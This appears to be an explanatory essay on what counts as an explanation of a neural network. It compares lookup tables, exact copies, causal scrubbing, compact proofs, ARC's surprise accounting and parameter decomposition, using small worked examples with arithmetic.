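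A table of outputs is trivial in the opposite way. The labels for the four inputs, 0, 1, 1 and 0, are enough to predict every output of the network on its dataset, so the table passes any test that checks only those outputs. But nothing in the table corresponds to h1 or h2, and it fits the second network, with g1 and g2, just as well.

The rules of causal scrubbing allow the table. Chan and colleagues permit any rewriting of the network that keeps its values on the dataset, and they acknowledge that some of these rewrites are trivial. A researcher can turn the calculation into a lookup table. If the network never makes an error, its loss is always zero, so the constant 0 can replace the whole calculation. The small network has a squared error of 0 on all four inputs, so an explanation consisting only of the constant 0 gets a perfect result.

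| | Network restated | Four-bit table |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the four inputs | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swaps of h1 | 16 of 16 | No variable to swap |
| Causal scrubbing | Passes | Passes after a rewrite |
| Labels on (2,0) and (2,1) | Both right | No entry |

Chan and colleagues reply that they designed the method to check whether a given explanation is faithful, not to produce mechanistic explanations or to admit only those. They say they prefer more specific hypotheses, other things being equal, such as one that separates a computation into three steps instead of treating it as a single step. But they leave others to define "more specific", and by that preference alone the restated network would rank very high.

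The definition from Ayonrinde and Jaburi rules out the table, which gives no causal steps, but not the restated network. That explanation concerns only the network, refers to weights and activations that exist, and runs from input to output without a gap. It is also falsifiable, since a mistake in copying a weight would lead to a wrong prediction. It meets their separate aim that an explanation should match the network's steps, because a copy has exactly the same activations.

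### The case for accepting the network

One could accept these results as they stand, because the restated network is exact and shorter accounts usually are not. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, points out that anything less than a full listing of parameters and activations loses some of the information behind a prediction, and that the loss grows with model size. Every simple description we tried of the small network's labels failed on some input outside the original four, except the one about the sum lying between 0.5 and 1.5.

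There may be no explanation shorter than the network itself. Suppose a network takes ten inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns a label of 0 or 1. There are 1,024 possible inputs, so a table of its labels has 1,024 bits, and there are 2^1024 such tables. Only 2^1014 − 1 descriptions are shorter than 1,014 bits, whatever language we use, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. For nearly all tables, then, the table itself is close to the shortest account of the outputs, and a compact network that computes it may be close to the shortest account of both the outputs and the steps that produce them.

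This argument counts all possible tables equally, but training does not pick them at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the world has regularities, that training data inherits them, and that a network generalises to the extent that it captures them. They equate structure with the possibility of a shorter description. But they note that networks trained on randomised data may memorise it without learning to generalise, and that even useful networks may have memorised some answers or rely on loose collections of rules of thumb.

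Language models have to memorise some things. A model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" is repeating a regularity of its training text, and studying the network won't derive the surname from anything simpler. Similarly, if a network has stored 1,000 random labels, nobody can shorten the list, but a researcher may be able to explain in a paragraph how the network recognises an input and retrieves its label. That explanation plus the list is no shorter than the list alone, but it separates the mechanism from the facts it stores, whereas the weights mix the two.

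There may be no shortcut for predicting some of a network's behaviour, even when that behaviour doesn't involve memorisation. Sarkar compares this to the motion of three bodies under gravity. Physicists know the exact equations, but no general formula gives the bodies' later positions, and in most cases they have to calculate the motion step by step. If part of a network's computation is like this, predicting its result may take about as much work as running it. The restated network would then be the best available predictor for individual inputs.

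### Why a copy is not enough

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener joked in 1945 that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. By a material model they meant a physical stand-in that a scientist can study in place of the original. Their serious point was that a stand-in that leaves nothing out is as hard to understand as the thing it replaces. They held that people can't understand any substantial part of the universe without abstraction, which means working with something similar but simpler.

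An exact copy of a network is useful for experiments, because a researcher can ablate units in it while the original stays in service, much as a vet can test a drug on a second cat. Whether the copy is also an explanation depends on what we want an explanation to do.

One thing we want is to predict the network, and to answer questions about what would happen if something were different, with less work than running it. The copy answers every question of this kind correctly, including questions about interventions, but each answer costs a full run. The cost matters most for questions about many inputs. Suppose each input to the small network is 1 with probability p, independently of the other, and we want the average output. One way to get it is from the structure:

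1. The inputs are never negative, so h1 is always x1 + x2, and its average is 2p.
2. h2 is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so its average is p².
3. The output is h1 − 2·h2, so its average is 2p − 2p².

For p = 0.1 this gives 0.18, and it gives the answer for any other p just as easily. If we instead ran the copy on random inputs, we would need about 1,500 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.01, and we would have to start again for each new p. Here we could also run all four inputs and weight the results by the inputs' probabilities, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that.

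Researchers at ARC, Christiano's organisation, are trying to make calculations of this kind work for larger networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by an ARC researcher, describes an algorithm that takes the weights of a simple layered network and estimates its average output over random inputs. It calculates statistics of the activations in one layer, starting with averages and variances, uses them to calculate those of the next layer, and continues to the output. To reach a given error, averaged over networks with random weights, it needs less computation than sampling. Trained networks are harder because their weights have structure that random weights lack, and the overview says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using such structure in an estimate. The requirement is therefore reasonable, and researchers can already meet it for random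 networks, but some trained networks may not have an account that takes little computation.

An explanation should also omit what makes no difference. On the input (1,1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 plus the weight on h2, which is −2. All four labels would stay the same if that weight were −1.5 or −100. To understand why (1,1) gets the label 0, someone needs to know that h2 cancels most of h1. The copy gives the exact weight without showing that most of its precision is irrelevant, much as "crimson" was too specific for the bird that pecks at anything red. Splitting h1 into two identical halves would also change the copy, although the network would run the same algorithm.

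Which details matter depends on the question. Sarkar cites research by Tim Miller showing that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and choose from many causes the ones that explain the difference. An employee who arrives late says that the bus was cancelled and leaves out how the bus works. If the question were about the small network's exact output instead of its label, −2 would matter and −1.5 would be wrong. If it were about the exact function on all numbers, almost every detail of the small network would matter, and the case for the copy would be much stronger. We could find out which details matter by changing them one at a time in a copy, but then the explanation would be our findings rather than the copy.

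The last requirement is that a person can understand the explanation. The small network meets this requirement easily because it can be written in three lines. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, and reading them aloud at one per second would take about 5,500 years. Sarkar reports that users understand less when an explanation gives them too much information. If people can take in only so much, explanations have to leave out a larger share of the model as models grow.

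This requirement, unlike the others, depends on who receives the explanation. A copy of the network takes the same computation to run and includes the same irrelevant details whether a person or a program receives it, but a program may have no trouble with its length. Anyone who rejects the network only because people can't read it should be prepared to accept it as an explanation for a machine. The better objection is that the network doesn't separate what matters from what doesn't, and that using it to answer any question requires running all of it.

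### Short but useless, long but useful

An explanation can be short without being good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding closely to compression, but they warn that a zip file of some data does not generally give more understanding than the data. Zipping a network's weights would likewise give a shorter exact account of the network, but one that is even harder to use.

The ARC overview gives AlphaZero as a more extreme case. AlphaZero learned board games such as Go by playing against itself, with no training set, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed is in principle enough to reproduce its weights exactly. But learning anything about AlphaZero's play from that program would require repeating the whole training run. The overview suggests that a useful description might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster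 to run.

A description can also be small without being useful. For example, a network built like the small network, but with 30 hidden units, can report whether the number of ones among 30 inputs is odd. Each hidden unit has 30 weights and a bias, and the output has 30 weights, which makes 960 constants, or 30,720 bits at 32 bits each. A table of the network's labels would need 2^30 bits, about 35,000 times as many. Yet a person reading the 960 constants might not notice that they compute parity.

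An explanation in a better form can be longer than the network. This happens when one unit carries several features. Suppose two features, u and v, are each 1 on a tenth of inputs, independently, and otherwise 0. A network has to report both of them after passing them through a single unit:

h = u − v

report of u = max(0, h)

report of v = max(0, −h)

The reports are right unless both features are 1. Then h is 0 and the network reports 0 for both, which is a squared error of 2. This happens on 1% of inputs, so the average loss is 0.02. Chan and colleagues would rewrite such a network so that each feature has its own place and the interference becomes a separate term:

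report of u = u − e

report of v = v − e

where e is 1 if both features are 1, and otherwise 0

The hypothesis is that the network outputs u and v, and that e is noise. Causal scrubbing replaces e with its value on another random input. The errors then occur on different inputs, but they are as frequent and as large as before, so the average loss is still 0.02 and the hypothesis passes. This works only if the errors are unstructured. If another part of the network compensated for them, the explanation would have to describe that part as well.

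This explanation replaces one activation with three quantities. In a large network, researchers would copy each group of units once for every feature it helps to compute. Chan and colleagues accept that the explanation would then generally be as large as a version of the network that gave every feature its own units, and they find it hard to see how to avoid this. In this example, the longer version shows that the unit stores two features and that its mistakes come from their collision. Neither fact is directly visible in h = u − v, so the explanation is informative even though it is bigger than what it explains.

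### Explanations as large as the network

ARC has gone furthest in giving up the requirement that explanations be short. In 2022 it described the hope that an explanation of a behaviour needs no more parameters than the model. For example, an explanation of why the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in GPT-3's output could have up to 175 billion parameters, which ARC called much too large for a human to understand. ARC considers finding an explanation that people can understand significantly harder than finding any explanation.

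The limit on size matters because a computer has to find the explanation. If a program found the model by trying every possible setting of the weights, searching through explanations of the same size would take no longer. If the program instead improved the model by small random changes, the limit would have to apply to each step. Given a good explanation of the current model, the change needed to explain the next version must be no larger than the change to the model. ARC considers it plausible that this reasoning extends to gradient descent, in which case the explanation could be trained alongside the network.

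Christiano's own counterexample to the simple hope comes from the game of life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some patterns behave as objects, such as the glider, which moves across the grid. The only explanation for a correlation between cells might be the behaviour of one pattern of 250 cells, which can take more bits to describe than the rules. An explanation can be larger than the rules by any amount.

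He keeps part of the hope by counting computation instead of bits. Gliders can cause a large correlation only if they often appear by chance as the game runs from a random start. A search that uses as much computation on random patterns as the game does would therefore find gliders about as quickly as the game produces them. His revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. He considers this plausible but has not proved it.

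ARC's aim was still about as ambitious in 2026. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, it hoped for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters. A separate estimating program would use this explanation to answer typical questions about the network with a fixed amount of computation. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need n bits of advice in addition to the explanation. A randomly chosen quantity should need no explanation, because the general estimating method should already be accurate for it.

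This explanation would be the same size as a copy of the weights, but a copy would not work. The estimator has to use the explanation to answer questions with less compute than sampling, and a copy gives the estimator nothing it didn't already have. ARC is strict about the explanation's form but not its size. ARC also cares how long an explanation takes to find, because one that took far longer to find than the network took to train would arrive too late to help.

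Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, separates two bets in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of this kind. He gives the second bet, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, less than a 50% chance. If we give random math problems to the language model GPT-5.6, he notes, the only way to learn how often it succeeds is to run it. The historical argument for the first bet has a weakness, since people found the phenomena in mathematics and physics by hand, and gradient descent finds far more complicated ones.

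### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Researchers who want people, and not only programs, to understand networks need a stronger assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture central to the field. They compare the concepts a machine uses with those a person understands. People already share some of the machine's concepts and could learn others through effort, good explanations or translation. The worry is about the rest, which they call alien concepts because they play a part in the machine's computation but no person could understand them.

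The strong form of the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of intelligent systems that contain "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour, which one might measure as a share of the variance explained. The model for this idea is computational universality, which means that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps a mind of a certain kind can likewise understand any other mind of its class.

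Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they give no arguments for the principle and leave its definition and proof to others. The principle is therefore an assumption about what researchers will find, and it is hard to test as stated. They have not defined the complexity class, so if people failed to understand some network, a defender could say that the network belongs to a higher class. They also haven't settled which behaviour counts as important. If only behaviour that people have managed to explain counts, the principle is true by definition.

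"Human-understandable" is the vaguest term. The strong form of the principle allows people plenty of time, memory devices and other tools. But with unlimited time and paper, a person could follow every multiplication in a network of any size. If following the steps counts as understanding, the network is its own human-understandable explanation and the principle is trivially true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi clearly want more than that, since they also list good, concise explanations among the aids, and they look for compressed accounts of the algorithm and the task rather than of the arithmetic. On this reading, the principle is a substantive conjecture that a better explanation than the network exists and that people can understand it.

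The successes so far give the bet some support. Modular addition networks contain an algorithm that people can learn in a few minutes, and a hand-written curve detector closely resembled a trained one. But these cases involved a small task or a small part of a network, often one where researchers had reason to expect a simple answer. The evidence is much weaker for the large language models that matter most.

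The weak form could still be true if a good deal of behaviour is memorised or irreducible, as long as people can follow an explanation of enough of the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider even this form essential. They write that researchers who hope to use mechanistic interpretability for the safety or ethics of AI should consider changing direction if it is false. If it is true, people could eventually learn whatever machines discover.

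ARC's programme does not depend on the principle. If a network's concepts were alien to us, a researcher could not read its algorithm, but a program might still use an explanation written in those concepts to estimate how often the network fails. The explanation could do something that a copy of the network cannot, even though nobody would understand it.

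## Can explanations be ranked by length and accuracy?

The restated network and the table of outputs can both get perfect scores on formal tests, but we might be able to rule them out by also penalizing length. If we prefer the shorter of two equally accurate explanations, we will reject a copy of the network whenever another exact explanation takes fewer bits. To rank explanations this way, we need a measure of length, a measure of accuracy and a rule for weighing one against the other. Researchers have proposed several combinations.

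### Proofs about a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by the proofs it makes possible. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were 99.92% accurate on average. They found that each network's single attention head gives a number about 3.4 times more attention each time the number goes up by 1, so 12 gets about twelve times the attention of 10. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates its output.

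The researchers prove theorems of the form "this network's accuracy over all sequences is at least b". Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the network's accuracy, and a record of that calculation for one network. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

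Two of the possible proofs require no understanding of the network. The empty proof has no steps and shows that accuracy is at least 0%. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. Someone with only a copy of the network would have to do the same to find its exact accuracy.

The proofs in between use the explanation to reduce the calculation. One relies on a theorem about this kind of transformer. If the network is right on certain simpler versions of a sequence, each with at most three different numbers, the theorem guarantees that it is right on the sequence itself. The order of the numbers also hardly affects the network, so the proof can assume the worst order each time. Together these shortcuts cut the calculation to about 2^25 operations, or 34 million. Shorter proofs use more of the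 explanation. Because the attention weights hardly depend on the last number in the sequence, a proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume its most harmful member.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Small numbers grouped | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
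| Small numbers grouped, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2^21 | 2^13 |

The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. Brute force leaves 2^30, one for each of the 64 output scores on each sequence. Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions. The researchers take this as evidence that short proofs both require and provide understanding.

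The refinement that raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% shows how understanding helps. Suppose a score is f + g, where f = y, g = −y and y is either 0 or 10. The sum is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each term separately gets 0 for f and −10 for g, so it can guarantee only −10, even though y cannot be 0 and 10 at once. Someone who understands how g depends on y can move the part of g that depends on y into f before taking the worst cases, which raises the guarantee to 0.

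These figures give only a partial ranking. The grouped proof with the refinement is better than the one without it, because it has a higher guarantee at about the same length. But the proof that guarantees 95.3% is sixteen times as long as the one that guarantees 70.2%, and the method provides no way to decide which is the better explanation. The best available trade-offs form a frontier, with the empty proof at one end and brute force at the other.

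### Why short proofs give weak guarantees

A proof has to hold whatever the unexplained parts of the network do. Gross and colleagues describe this as a pessimal ablation, in which we replace every unexplained activation with the value that does the most damage. In the small exclusive-or network, the output is h1 − 2·h2. Suppose we understand h1 but know only that h2 is 0 or 1. On (0,0), the output is 0 or −2, so the label is correct either way. On (0,1) and (1,0), it is 1 or −1, and on (1,1) it is 2 or 0, so in each case one of the values gives a wrong label. We can guarantee only 25% accuracy. If we resample h2 from the data instead, 69% of the labels are correct.

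The gap between the proven bound and the actual error grows with the number of unexplained parts. If 100 errors of size 0.1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues ran into this when they simplified the calculation of attention scores, which multiplies several matrices. Replacing the whole product with a very simple matrix causes only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

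A closer match between explanation and network tends to give a stronger guarantee. One class of proofs assumes that attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for networks where this assumption was closer to the truth, though the relationship was loose (R² of 0.41 in the clearest case). The guarantee also depends on how well the prover can bound what the explanation leaves out, so we can't tell from a weak guarantee alone whether the explanation or the bounding is at fault.

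The case study is also limited to one-layer transformers without the nonlinear layers that language models have. The researchers say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights into the networks. They never found a much shorter way to check the copying step.

ARC, which funded the project, thinks that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Jacob Hilton, ARC, 2024) explains that it is very hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, although mathematicians expect it because there is no known reason for any digit to be more common. ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning in heuristic explanations, which assume that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, give a best guess on that basis,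 and revise the guess if someone finds more. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, ARC produced such an explanation by estimating the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees were.

### Surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation has no proof whose steps we could count, so ARC measures its quality in bits of surprise. An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads and 0 bits for a certainty. The formula is

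total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

An explanation's surprise increases each time it relies on something that could easily have been otherwise. The behaviour's surprise is high if the behaviour is still unlikely given the explanation. These two terms correspond to proof length and tightness of the bound, but both are measured in bits, so we can add them.

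Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Both halves of the circuit, top and bottom, take all eight inputs, and each is a tree of seven gates with the same layout. A final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible input combinations, and we want to explain why.

With **no explanation**, we know only that each output could be TRUE or FALSE, so each of the 256 outputs has a surprise of 1 bit. Adding the explanation's length of 0 bits gives a total of 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

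**The final gate is OR.** An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Specifying that the gate is OR rather than AND takes 1 bit, and each output has a surprise of only log2(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

**The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which gives 15 pairs. In the eight pairs closest to the inputs, exactly one of the two wires has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Counterparts therefore tend to carry opposite values, and the calculation goes as follows:

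1. Next to the inputs, the two wires in a pair always disagree, so their correlation is −1.
2. When the wires pass through a pair of matching gates, the disagreement survives if one gate is AND and the other OR, and vanishes if they are the same. We have not yet looked at which gates match, so on average the correlation halves.
3. After three layers of gates it is −0.125 at the final OR gate, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

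Each of the 15 pairs costs 1 bit, and so does the OR gate. The total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.

The bottom half also has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. Describing this pattern takes another 7 bits, for a total of 23. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One half must therefore be TRUE, which makes the output TRUE. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

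Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, negating a copy of it and joining the two with an OR gate, so unless one arose by chance, there is no further pattern to find. When we don't know how a network was produced, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If they match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

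Under surprise accounting, a copy of the network does not reduce the surprise at all, because the 256 bits for "no explanation" already assume that we have the circuit. Running the copy on every input would not help either, because each TRUE would be another unexplained coincidence.

### When a lookup table is good enough

A table of a network's outputs takes as many bits to write as the behaviour's surprise before any explanation. Under ARC's rule, the table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total, counting both the explanation's length and the surprise that remains. We should expect this for a network that has memorised random labels. If the network gets its answers by generalising, an explanation of how it generalises should have a lower total than the table.

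Under this rule, the four-row table for the small exclusive-or network ranks above a mechanistic explanation, although the explanation based on counting the ones reveals much more about how the network works. The network's four correct labels have a surprise of 4 bits, while an explanation that only checked the signs of its seven non-zero constants would take 7 bits. The order reverses for the network that reports whether the number of ones among 30 inputs is odd, because its table is vastly longer than its list of weights. The rank of a mechanistic explanation therefore depends on how many outputs it accounts for, so a researcher can raise or lower it by choosing a larger or smaller dataset.

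### Minimum description length

Statisticians have long used a similar rule to choose between models of data. The minimum description length principle picks the model M that minimises

L(data) = L(M) + L(data given M)

where L is a length in bits. L(M) is the cost of stating the model, and the other term is the cost of stating whatever the model gets wrong.

The result depends on what we count as the data. If the data are the 256 inputs to Hilton's circuit, each paired with the output TRUE, the best model is a circuit that always outputs TRUE, or "x1 OR (NOT x1)" if we have to use gates. This model is extremely short and makes no mistakes, but it gives us no information about the original circuit. Hilton distinguishes description length, which is for choosing a model, from a heuristic explanation, which has to account for the model we already have.

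Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, avoid the problem by treating the network's own functions as the data. Their explanations divide the network into parts, show in a diagram how the parts connect, and describe each part in terms that people understand. An explanation must meet two conditions. First, a part's place in the diagram and the function it computes must lead us to the same conclusions about it. Second, we must be able to reconstruct each part's function from its description to within a tolerance ε. The description "a mathematical function" is true of any part but fails the second condition, as does an explanation that only predicts the network's final output.

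Instead of adding up length and inaccuracy, Gauderis and colleagues fix ε in advance and look for the shortest explanation that stays within it. They can do this because a network, unlike a noisy dataset, is fully known. They split the length into two costs:

total length = representation complexity + interpretation complexity

Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the diagram and the contents of each part, and a program can calculate it. Interpretation complexity is the effort of connecting those parts to a person's concepts, which varies from person to person. The researchers count a new division of the network as an improvement if it reduces representation complexity by more than it increases interpretation complexity.

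The worked example is a hand calculation, not an experiment on a trained network. A linear classifier takes 64 input features and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Each parameter counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram counts as 16.

| Division of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
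| Animal and colour parts that share a hidden layer | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Colour part reads only its own input | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The shortest description is also the one that separates the animal mechanism from the colour mechanism, as we would hope. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than which description is shorter, but that ranking also depends on the bits assigned. If each parameter took 1 bit and each box or wire still took 16, the totals would be 304, 368 and 344 bits, and the single box would have the shortest description. Only the comparison between the last two rows holds for any assignment of bits, because the fully separated version has fewer parameters, boxes and wires.

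Gauderis and colleagues prove that their total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest way to state the explanation. A new division can therefore lower the total without making the explanation shorter.

### Splitting a network's parameters

Some researchers already train programs to minimise description length. In parameter decomposition, they write a network's full list of weights as a sum of components, so that only a few components matter for any one input. If the method works, each component is a mechanism. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). In simplified form, they want the components to add up to the original weights and to minimise the average over inputs of

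sum over active components of (α · rank + log2 C)

Here C is the number of components, so log2 C is the number of bits needed to say which one is active. The rank of a component is the number of independent directions in which it acts, and more directions take longer to describe. The researchers choose the constant α.

Suppose a network has four rank-1 mechanisms, each active on a tenth of inputs, independently of the others. We could keep them separate, join them into two pairs, or merge all four. A merged component counts as active whenever any of its mechanisms is active.

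| Decomposition | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate components | 1.00 | 1.20 | **1.60** |
| Two pairs | 0.76 | **1.14** | 1.90 |
| One merged component | **0.69** | 1.38 | 2.75 |

Each column has a different winner (in bold) for the same network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes α as setting the resolution of the decomposition. At α = 0, all components merge and the method returns the network's own weights, so the length penalty produces the trivial explanation it was supposed to exclude.

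Researchers know which mechanisms they should find in toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that their newer method identifies these mechanisms better than the attribution-based one, which took too much computation, was sensitive to its settings and tended to shrink the weights it learned. The newer method also worked on slightly larger and more complex models. These results are evidence that the approach can find mechanisms where they exist. But knowing the correct mechanisms also makes it easier to tell whether α is set well, and nobody knows them for a language model.

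*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the approach to language models, including a two-layer model trained on simple stories. It groups small components into larger ones by a similar rule, in which a constant α again weighs the length of the matrices we have to inspect against the length of the list of components involved. The paper acknowledges assuming that people find longer causal accounts harder to understand.

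### Does the shortest explanation depend on the language?

Every length in this section depends on the choice of language or background assumption. In the circuit example, noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit because Hilton considers only AND and OR gates and treats them as equally likely. ARC calls such a background a reference class, meaning a population of circuits from which we imagine drawing ours at random. In this example's reference class, each wire also has a NOT gate with probability one half.

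A small change in the reference class can alter the ranking. If only a quarter of the wires have NOT gates, two counterpart wires are alike with probability 0.625, which takes 0.68 bits to encode, and different with probability 0.375, which takes 1.42 bits. The pattern of NOT gates has seven pairs that are alike and eight that differ, so it takes about 16.1 bits instead of 15. This raises the total for that explanation from 107.17 to about 108.2 bits, which puts it below the explanation that mentions only the OR gate. The full explanation rises to about 24 bits and still ranks first by a wide margin.

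A bigger change to the reference class also changes which explanation wins. If the class consists of circuits that join a random half to its own negation with an OR gate, every circuit in it always outputs TRUE. The behaviour is then unsurprising, and the empty explanation gets a perfect total of 0 bits. Somebody had to discover that this was the right class, and that discovery should add bits to the total, but how many would depend on yet another background assumption.

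Description length has the same weakness. Cosma Shalizi's 2003 overview *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* points out that a malicious or short-sighted person can always reduce a particular dataset's complexity to one bit by adding a model that predicts exactly that dataset and giving it a one-bit name. To prevent this, we have to fix the language before we see the data, or in this case the network.

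Hilton has acknowledged that the choice of reference class is arbitrary and is an obstacle to formalising heuristic explanations. In 2024, while a paper on the subject was in preparation, he wrote that the core issue remained unresolved. He also wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes or use ones that don't match any precise probability distribution. Allowing these would make the totals harder to compare.

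The standard defence of ranking by length comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a constant, because we can always add a translator to the program. If one explanation is shorter than another by a large enough margin, it is therefore shorter in both languages. The gap between 23 and 107 bits is too small to guarantee this, because a translator between two programming languages can easily take thousands of bits. The defence is much stronger for very large networks, where explanations may run to billions of bits, but it doesn't help when two explanations are nearly the same length, however long they are.

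Gauderis and colleagues instead choose the language to suit the purpose. They propose a code that gives short names to the kinds of structure we expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that if the code ranks structures in order of their difficulty for people, any compression of the network also makes the explanation better in their sense. The proof is sound, but meeting its condition requires finding out which structures people understand, which is most of what we wanted to know. Two groups of researchers who disagree about that will use different codes and may pick different explanations.

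Length is also a flawed measure because it counts noise. A string of random digits has no short program, so its Kolmogorov complexity is about as high as possible, yet "it's random" tells us everything important about it. ARC's 2026 overview mentions sophistication, which counts only the bits needed to specify a set in which the object is a typical member. For a network that has memorised 1,000 random labels, the set could be "networks that store a list of 1,000 labels and look them up", which takes few bits to specify and leaves out the labels themselves. The overview describes ARC's ideas for using sophistication as tentative.

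### Ties

Even if everyone agreed on a language, there might not be a single best explanation. In the table for the four mechanisms, the best decomposition at α = 1 has two pairs, but there are three ways to pair the mechanisms, and all three have the same length, 1.14 bits. Each implies that different mechanisms belong together, and length gives no reason to prefer one. The tie arises partly because we gave all four mechanisms the same frequency. In a real network the frequencies would differ slightly, and the shortest pairing would then depend on small differences in the dataset.

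Near-ties are probably more common. The circuit explanations total 107.25 and 107.17 bits, but one mentions a single gate and the other describes a pattern across 15 pairs of wires. These two are compatible because the longer one includes the shorter, but similar totals don't guarantee compatibility.

We also usually cannot be sure that we have found the shortest explanation. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so a shorter explanation may always exist. In the circuit example, Hilton knew he could stop searching at 23 bits because he had built the circuit himself.

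### From surprise to estimation

ARC still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding of a network. By this standard, the total surprise should be as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* applied the standard to very small networks trained on simple tasks. One has 10 parameters, takes two numbers and outputs the position of the second largest, with an error on about one in 13,000 inputs.

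ARC explains this network by dividing the possible inputs into regions where the output is a simple weighted difference of the two numbers. The explanation has to check the following:

- the signs of the 10 parameters and the sizes of four of them, for 14 bits;
- which number has the larger weight in each of four regions, for 4 bits;
- that the weights are equal to within one part in 2^11 in each of the two remaining regions, for about 22 bits.

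The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers it plausible that training needed about as much optimisation, so it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding, but it did not measure the optimisation. Checking region by region also becomes infeasible in deeper networks, where the number of regions grows exponentially.

ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and finds the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out that several of its units track quantities such as the largest number so far. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand, which is 99% accurate. They still call their explanation incomplete because they could not match most of the trained units to units in the handmade network or use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy.

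In the same post, ARC says that it is now less focused on full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting. It pays more attention to a practical measure: how close an explanation lets us get to a network's true average output for a given amount of computation. The comparison is with random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the aim as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For a network M with a suitable explanation, and a budget equal to N runs of the network, there should be an estimate with

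average squared error ≤ (variance of M's output) / N

which is what we would expect from N random samples. As in ARC's earlier work, the explanation may be as large as the network.

Knowing a network's structure can let us do far better than this minimum. Suppose that a network's output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and that each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Someone who knows this structure can estimate that probability by estimating each condition separately, which takes about 3 million samples in total, rather than the roughly 10^18 they would need without it.

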